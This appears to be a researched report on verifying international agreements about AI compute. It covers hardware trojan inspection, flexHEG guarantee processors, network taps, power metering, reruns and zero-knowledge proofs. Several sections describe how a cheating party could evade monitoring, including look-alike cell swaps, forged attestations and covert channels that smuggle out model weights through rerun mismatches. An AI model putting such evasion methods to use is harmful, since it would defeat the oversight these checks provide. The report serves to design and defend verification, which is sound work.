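The software found 37 of the 40 changes. Dust and debris affected 161 cells and caused some of the false alarms. At 28 nm, a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells. The team expected a clean room and a microscope made for chip work to improve the results.

The team released its images, and Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues used them to find out why 28 nm was harder (*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, 2026). Their improved method missed none of the 2023 changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But they found pairs of cells that do different jobs and look the same in the images. By their measure, there were five such pairs at 28 nm, one each at 90 and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm.

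This makes the 2023 detection rates look too optimistic for a treaty. That trial made changes at random positions, and many swapped cells that look quite different. A skilled saboteur would swap cells that look alike. In a worked example on an open processor design, Dorschel and colleagues found that a few such swaps could remove the barrier between ordinary programs and the most protected parts of the system. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not help much, because the cells have the same visible pattern. Methods that reveal dopants might distinguish some of them.

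The proposed remedy is to identify the look-alikes in a library and avoid using them, which has little effect on the design's size or speed. A verifier could reasonably require this before accepting a design, but it has to be done before manufacture, so it can't help with chips that are already in data centers.

Hardening the layout in other ways also seems to have limits. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three expert attackers. Even the best layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

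Size is the other obstacle. Imaging the 0.962 square millimeters inspected on the 28 nm chip took about 37 hours per square millimeter. Nvidia's H100 has 814 square millimeters of silicon. At the same rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer of one GPU, and the H100's smaller features would slow the work further.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

It is more practical to open and inspect only the root of trust, which takes up a small part of a chip. Two projects already publish root-of-trust designs.

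OpenTitan, which Google and several partners started in 2019, is a design for a complete security chip. Anyone can read its circuit descriptions, firmware and tests. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, began making production chips in 2025, with Google as an early customer. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a block that goes inside a larger chip such as a processor or GPU. It measures the first firmware to load and holds the chip's identity. Its circuit description and firmware are also open. AMD said it would start building Caliptra into its products in 2026.

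Neither project opens everything a verifier would want to see. The factory's cell library and the final layout normally stay confidential. The noise circuit behind the random number generator also stays closed, because it comes from the company that builds the chip. This was also the part of RDRAND that users were least able to check.

As of 2026, no leading AI accelerator has an entirely open design. Nvidia helped found Caliptra, but the GPUs with attestation that customers can buy today depend on Nvidia's own closed root of trust. AMD has a general plan to use Caliptra in its products, but the plan does not establish that any particular accelerator contains it.

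An open root of trust inside a closed chip would still be an improvement, because outsiders could review the code that makes the first measurements. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier would have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses this root of trust. Otherwise it could be a decoy that passes inspection while the chip relies on a hidden circuit.

### The flexHEG proposal

The most ambitious plan is to put an open device next to each AI chip and seal the two up together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls such devices flexHEGs. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the report.

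Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check what the AI chip was doing and sign a short statement about it. For example, many devices together could certify that a company had used less than an agreed amount of computing to train a model, without revealing the exact amount or any details of the model.

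If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that erased the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. The circuit could also blow enough microscopic fuses to ruin the AI chip permanently. The chip's memory would also be inside the enclosure, which should block the kind of access Chuang and colleagues used to extract attestation keys from ordinary servers.

The guarantee processor's design is also easier to publish than the GPU's. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the proposal, argues that the processor can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator, and that a company could publish its design without giving away trade secrets. Outsiders could then compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra to save time. They would also like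 Nvidia to publish the design of the equivalent controller in its GPUs.

They expect trust to grow in stages. Early versions might use existing confidential computing features, with locks, seals and cameras for physical protection. If governments later wanted a treaty, each side's experts would go through every design decision and investigate any that nobody could justify. Inspectors would dismantle some of the parts to check whether they matched the documents, and an international body would eventually oversee the factories and keep a register of powerful AI chips.

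Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and that the full design could take several years. They also describe limits that openness would not remove. A guarantee processor cannot detect whether someone searching for software flaws means to repair or exploit them. Any state that can make its own chips could leave the agreement by making chips without the device.

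### How many chips to inspect

Inspecting a chip this closely destroys it. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods that leave the chip intact need a particle accelerator to reach a useful resolution, and that infrared imaging is too coarse. A verifier therefore has to inspect a random sample of chips and draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose 1 percent of the chips in a data center have a trojan, and inspection always detects it. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of being clean, so the chance that 300 are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. Inspecting 300 random chips would therefore find at least one trojan about 95 percent of the time. The total number of chips in the data center barely affects this figure, as long as it is much larger than 300.

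The result depends heavily on how many chips the cheat needs to alter and on how good the inspection is:

| Share of chips altered | Chance that inspection spots an altered chip | Chance that 300 chips reveal the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 70% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 3% |
| Any | 0% | 0% |

The 70 percent in the second row comes from the 28 nm trial, assuming for simplicity that each trojan is a single change. A larger sample makes up for fairly poor inspection, but it doesn't help against a trojan that the method cannot detect at all, such as a swap between look-alike cells.

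Sampling works best against a dishonest factory that changes the masks, because every chip made from those masks would have the trojan and one good inspection could be enough. It also works reasonably well against a cheat who needs thousands of altered GPUs for a secret training run. It works worst when an attack needs only a few altered chips. In a data center with 100,000 GPUs, the second-to-last row of the table corresponds to ten altered chips, and an attacker might use a signing key stolen from just one of them to forge reports for other machines.

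At $30,000 each, 300 H100s would cost a manageable $9 million, or 0.3 percent of the price of 100,000. Microscope time is a bigger problem, so Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as a known security module. If that module covered one square millimeter, scanning one layer of it on 300 chips would take about 11,200 hours at the rate of the 28 nm trial, or roughly seven weeks with ten microscopes.

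But a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose to save time by grinding different copies of the chip down to different layers and scanning them all at once. To keep the 95 percent chance of detecting a trojan confined to any one layer, the verifier would need 300 chips per layer, or 30,000 chips worth $900 million for 100 layers. Under most treaties, verifiers would have to scan fewer layers or take longer.

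Inspectors would also have to deal with false alarms. The 28 nm chip produced 360, so 300 similar chips would produce over 100,000. Comparing the chips should remove many of these, since dust falls in different places on each chip, while a change to the masks appears in the same place on all of them. This wouldn't help inspectors find a change made to only a few chips.

All of these methods assume that the published design contains no backdoors. The imaging trials assumed this too, because they were about untrustworthy factories. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who also distrusts the designer has to search the design itself for backdoors. A Chinese inspector examining an Nvidia GPU would be in this position.

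### Equipment for nuclear inspections

Arms control researchers have worked on a smaller version of this problem for about thirty years. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, but the country that owns it can't let the inspector see the detailed radiation measurements, since they would reveal the warhead's design. The usual answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and displays only whether the object passed. The inspector fears the device will pass a fake, and the owner fears it will leak secrets.

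At Princeton University, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype for warhead inspections around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. Nobody designing a chip in 1975 could have planned a backdoor for an inspection decades later. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, large enough to examine under a microscope, so an inspector could check that an old chip was genuine.

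This is a clever way to get a processor that both sides might accept, but it works because the task is so small. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 23 million times as many as the 6502. And no thirty-year-old chip could keep up with a modern GPU's data.

Cankaya concludes from this history that nuclear researchers failed to build mutually trusted electronics any more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. He quotes a review of the field that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. The comparison with AI is imperfect because nuclear researchers have never had the money that AI companies spend on chips, but more money does not obviously help. Both sides still have to be convinced that nothing is hidden, and a rival with a large budget is also better at hiding things.

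### Whether to pursue chips that both sides trust

Cankaya recommends that researchers "strongly" lower the priority of making general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. He accepts that specially protected chips exist for uses such as air defense networks. But those only have to satisfy one country, and even then securing the supply chain takes years and expensive facilities. He would rather have each side use its own devices and compare the results, so that both sides need to inspect only very simple parts, such as glass fibers that split a beam of light.

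He overstates his evidence when he describes dopant trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, a claim Sugawara and colleagues had disproved in 2014. His conclusion still holds up fairly well, because their chip was from the 180 nm generation, and the later trials had trouble detecting much more visible changes at 28 nm.

Cankaya's disagreement with Petrie and colleagues is narrower than it looks. Petrie and colleagues ask rivals to trust only a small open processor beside the GPU, not the whole GPU. They also plan for a technology that could take years to mature, while Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, using parts they can already buy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are in between. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but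 think engineers could probably design and test one version of the flexHEG idea in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also stress that access for human inspectors can often replace technology that isn't ready.

The two sides differ most over the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues need it to withstand a state that has the device in its own building. Cankaya doubts that anyone can guarantee this against a highly capable adversary soon, if ever, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment. The record of physical attacks on commercial chips supports Cankaya's view for now. If the equipment has to be watched anyway, the enclosure adds protection but doesn't have to be perfect.

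Speed is also a problem for the guarantee processor. It has to handle everything that passes in and out of a GPU, but the features that make a chip easy to inspect, such as few transistors and an old manufacturing generation, also make it slow. According to Baker and colleagues, the fastest connections between AI chips carry on the order of a terabyte per second. A device that only signed reports or hashed a sample of the data could be much simpler. It seems realistic to give such a device an open design that avoids look-alike cells, and to take apart a few hundred randomly chosen chips. For a whole AI accelerator, Cankaya's advice is sound.

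## Checking AI chips from outside

An inspector who can't take a whole GPU apart can check it from outside by recording the data that goes in and out, measuring its power use and repeating some of its work on another machine. The GPU's own attestation is then one piece of evidence among several.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues sort the ways of checking large-scale AI work into six layers. Each could in principle establish compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to get past all six.

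| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed logs of what the chips did | The verifier may not trust the manufacturer |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips or servers | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Power meters and other sensors | Electricity use, compared with the declared work | Power is only a rough guide to computing |
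| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | People can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Taps and sensors are separate from the chips, so engineers could design them for security from the start and add some versions to chips already in use. The verifier would also rerun the declared work to help check whether the prover described it truthfully. Power readings help show whether the same chips did anything else. Taps can help with both checks, but none of these methods finds a data center that the verifier doesn't know about.

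### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing over a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps to keep records for regulators. Cankaya cites the exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its traffic.

The closer a tap is to the chip, the more it reveals and the harder it is to install. An accelerator exchanges data with its memory and with neighboring accelerators over proprietary connections, which engineers would have to modify or replace to install a tap. Connections between servers follow more open standards and are about a tenth as fast, at around 100 gigabytes per second. But a tap there misses everything that happens inside a server. Recording all the data at that rate would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the taps would have to record random samples or process the data as it passes.

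In the procedure that Baker and colleagues sketch, the samples include kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs. The verifier reruns some of them on secured chips to confirm that the instructions do what they should. It then has to work out whether the kernels and data match only the program that the prover declared, but nobody has a complete method for this.

Taps also conflict with Confidential Computing, so a treaty couldn't get the full benefit of both simply by adding taps to fully encrypted GPUs. If the GPUs encrypt the traffic between them, a tap records only scrambled data unless the prover gives the analysis machines its keys. One workaround is to turn on Confidential Computing only for occasional tests of a small part of the hardware.

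### Power meters

Power use is hard to falsify without physical changes, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

Estimating how much computing a chip has done from the electricity it used is harder. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may run at less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of its theoretical maximum operations, depending on the work and how well engineers have organized it. Power use also doesn't rise in proportion to speed, and temperature matters too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

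One method is to count the hours in which chips were active and ask how many of them the declared work explains:

Hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × highest plausible utilization)

A chip's utilization is the share of its theoretical peak speed that it achieves. In the earlier example, 10,000 GPUs each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, which is 6.9 million chip-hours. If each chip's peak is 10^15 operations per second, utilization is 40 percent. A verifier who assumes that 40 percent is the highest achievable utilization will conclude that the 10^25 operations account for all of the chip-hours.

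But training runs commonly reach about 50 percent utilization. If the verifier assumes that figure, the declared run accounts for only 5.6 million chip-hours, and an honest prover that ran at 40 percent has to explain another 1.4 million. If the verifier assumes 40 percent and the prover secretly reaches 50, the prover can finish the declared work early and use the remaining 1.4 million chip-hours for another 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the declared run.

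The verifier could reduce this uncertainty by helping an honest prover reach the assumed efficiency, or by checking whether power use over time matches what the declared work should produce. A cheating prover might imitate the expected pattern, however. Sensors are therefore best suited to agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing, and the amount they can tolerate will shrink as developers learn to train capable models with fewer operations.

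### Rerunning samples of the work

During training, developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the numbers (weights) that make up the model. A verifier can pick two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the training from the earlier one and check whether it produces the later one. For a finished model, the verifier can rerun a random sample of users' requests.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the training happened as declared. A prover might submit code that only imitates training and inserts results prepared in advance, or might join records from different runs into one. A few random reruns would probably miss the joins. Baker and colleagues list countermeasures, such as starting from verifiably random weights, putting the training data in a verifiably random order, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorized the data used just before it was saved. Researchers have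 tested these only in limited experiments. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which can happen in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

Reruns also need a computer that won't leak the prover's secrets or give the verifier false results. Scher and Thiergart considered this shared infrastructure hard to build. Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters", in which the verifier supplies and runs the machines while the prover controls what leaves the room. Cankaya's 2026 design instead gives each side its own computer.

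### One check from start to finish

When someone sends a question to a chatbot in a monitored data center, the question and the reply pass through a tap on the cable between the servers and the outside world. The tap has no information about what the traffic means. It divides the traffic into groups of packets, hashes each group and sends out only the hashes. The hashes don't disclose the traffic, but they stop the prover from substituting different data later.

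The hashes travel over an optical fiber that splits in two, so the prover and the verifier receive the same ones at almost the same time. Each side stores the hashes and timestamps them itself, because the last digits of a timestamp from the tap could hide a message. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else. It also keeps the traffic and a manifest, which records what each stretch of hashes contains.

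Perhaps months later, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes that covers this exchange. Its request enters an isolated group of computers inside the prover's data center over a one-way link. The group has one computer that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and, in Cankaya's recommended version, one from a third party. The prover has to give all of them the original traffic.

Each computer then does the same job separately. It hashes the traffic and compares the result with the stored hashes. It reassembles the question and the reply, runs the declared model on the question and checks that the model produces the same reply. It also checks that the treaty's rules are met, for example that the model is on an approved list.

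The computers compare their verdicts and send out a result only if the verdicts agree. If nothing is wrong, the result can be just the list of hashes they checked. A prover who can't produce traffic that matches the hashes fails the check. If the rerun gives a different reply, or the computers disagree with each other, the two sides have to investigate.

### Why each side needs to trust only its own processor

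To avoid accepting a false record, the verifier can hash the traffic with its own tap and repeat the work on its own computer. A corrupt machine on the prover's side therefore cannot by itself make a false record pass.

The prover worries that the verifier's devices will leak its secrets. To detect leaks, the prover receives a copy of everything the devices send and can calculate what they should have sent, so any extra data would show up as a mismatch. A device built to leak might still hide a signal in the timing or wavelength of its light. To remove such signals, the prover's own equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it with different timing. The verifier also gets a copy of this output to check that the prover hasn't altered the message.

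Rerunning a large model takes a powerful GPU, which neither side can fully inspect. In the design, each side builds a small, simple computer that gives instructions to an ordinary GPU. This computer sends the GPU the question but withholds the reply the prover claims to have given. Because a corrupted GPU doesn't have the expected reply, it can't fake it and has to do the calculation.

That protection is weaker if the prover's chips and the GPU doing the rerun share a backdoor, since both might give the same wrong answer. Baker and colleagues suggest the prover could also convert its code to run on hardware the verifier trusts.

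Both sides have to inspect the parts that control where the light goes. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together so that light entering one continues down both, which Cankaya describes as "Glass touching glass". An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction. These parts contain no circuits that could hide a backdoor, and inspectors can examine them under a microscope. They should also be easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory without warning. The enclosures around the equipment also need to be inspected.

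### How far this resembles mixing

One part of the design does mix random numbers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the tap as part of a gateway at the edge of the data center. Some fields in network packets should hold unpredictable values, and a prover could use them to smuggle data out. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither side has chosen.

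To make these numbers, each side's device picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both devices then reveal their numbers, which are combined with XOR. If either number is random, so is the result. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, which rules out the kind of cancelling that worried some Linux users in 2013.

Comparing verdicts is also like mixing random number sources in that each side is protected as long as its own device is honest. But mixing still works when one source fails. If one of the computers in Cankaya's design fails or lies, the result is an alarm to investigate rather than a verdict. The same is true of using several attestors.

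Verifying AI chips from outside would also cost far more than adding a random source to a kernel, which costs almost nothing. Cankaya hopes to keep the price of verification below 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. Replacing the 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, so even at 1 percent, verifying them would cost $1.2 billion.

Unlike mixing, taps also need physical security, because they are useful only if data can't leave by another route, such as radio waves, sound or the power lines. Cankaya therefore wants guards, cameras, filters on the power lines, and jammers to drown out hidden radio signals. He thinks limiting hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a short answer from a secret calculation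 could get out in seconds. The group of checking computers needs even stricter protection, because the verifier's machine in it handles the prover's secrets and a leak of a few bits could matter.

### When a rerun gives a different answer

An honest prover's work may not reproduce exactly, because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once (the batch size). A tiny difference can occasionally make a chatbot choose a different word, which may change the rest of the reply.

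If the verifier tolerates small mismatches, a prover can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that even with a good statistical check, a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every GPU is fully busy and the prover controls all the output. They estimate that faked hardware failures could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

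Eliminating the mismatches would be better. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a finished model's output on Nvidia hardware can be reproduced exactly without slowing it down. The software has to avoid operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The prover also has to record details such as the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, the division of work among chips and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The verifier can then repeat the work on identical hardware or use software that imitates the chip's rounding.

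*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) is more cautious. It lists more things to record, including cache contents, the order of requests and the state of the random number generator. Even with all of these, it says, an exact match can fail, and a record guarantees only that people can see known differences and diagnose a failed rerun. That is probably a better guide to what a busy commercial service would achieve at first. A mismatch that engineers can explain is much less damaging to a treaty than one they can't, but investigators would still have to spend time on it.

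These results apply to running finished models. For training, Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which differences caused by hardware were small compared with signs of cheating, so an approximate rerun may be enough to catch a false record. But training uses many more machines, so the verifier would have to put one monitored boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster connections inside it.

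### Signal's three enclaves

The messaging app Signal has tried spreading trust over hardware from several vendors. Users who lose their phones need a secret key to recover their account data. Signal lets them protect a backup of this key with a short PIN, which is safe only if something limits the number of guesses. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) described SVR3, a system that divided this job among three kinds of enclave (trusted execution environment): Intel's in Microsoft's cloud, AMD's in Google's cloud and Amazon's own in Amazon's cloud.

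An attacker would have had to break all three at about the same time to get past the limit on guesses. The servers cost a quarter of a cent per user per year, and recovering a key took about a third of a second. In July 2024, part of the system was running for millions of users, and Signal was still deploying the rest.

Signal seems to have dropped SVR3. The release notes for its software library, collected in openSUSE's *File libsignal.changes of Package libsignal* (2026), show that SVR3 was removed from the code connecting the library to the apps in January 2025, and that all support for it was gone by April. They give no reason. Signal was still updating SVR3's predecessor, SVR2, which relies only on Intel's enclaves, in February 2026. SVR3 is good evidence that engineers can spread trust over several vendors cheaply, but it is no longer a working example.

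Signal's design was also closer to mixing random number sources than to treaty verification, because it protected a secret and needed only one sound enclave to do so. However, users could recover a key only if all three enclaves were working. Signal openly accepted this kind of risk and wrote that it would rather discard every secret in the system than expose one.

Even then, the three vendors were less independent than they looked. The physical attack that Chuang and colleagues announced in 2025 worked on both Intel and AMD processors, so someone with access to the right servers at Microsoft and Google would then have had to defeat only Amazon's enclaves. All three are also American companies, subject to the same government.

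### What exists so far

Nobody has built a complete system for checking AI chips from outside. Cankaya describes his design in a working draft and asks experts to point out mistakes. The gateway exists only as a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues note that Google processes traffic at 37 gigabits per second on an ordinary server, and that other researchers have removed hidden signals from traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Those researchers used a reprogrammed commercial switch, but a treaty would probably need a purpose-built device that is harder to tamper with, and nobody has made one. Cankaya and colleagues expect a first demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers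 for a few months. Specialists would then have to try to break the device, since one that works in a laboratory may still fail when a state attacks it.

Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared ways of tapping data center cables and started experiments on memory wiping. In a memory wipe, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. As far as he knows, nobody has shown that response times can distinguish one server's memory from another's, so the party being checked might be able to keep the random data on a different machine.

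Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the group of checking computers. Such a proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, so the verifier's devices would never handle the prover's data. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly, or about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could check a fleet of 200,000 GPUs this way. If all the proofs from one day passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rules. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic and don't copy a GPU's exact rounding, so mismatches with the GPU's output would again be a problem.

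The analysis of the evidence is also unfinished. Hausenloy and Li used Anthropic's Claude model to build an inspector that judges whether chips are training a model or running one, based on readings such as power, memory use and temperature. The inspector is a demonstration, and the party being checked would try to fool it. Baker and colleagues wrote that most of the problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025.

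The human layers need far less new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini, so a large violation might involve hundreds of people who could report it. A treaty could protect them by requiring relevant employees to regularly visit an office run by the verifier, so that the prover couldn't tell who had reported something. Interviewers could look for inconsistent answers, and intelligence agencies could search for evidence without the prover's cooperation. These layers also help protect the technical ones, because tampering with chips or taps takes accomplices, who could report it. For example, a state that hid a data center underwater to avoid satellites might need help from one of the few companies that know how to build one. But a careful state could limit a violation to a small, loyal group, and that group could shrink as AI systems take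 over more of the engineering.
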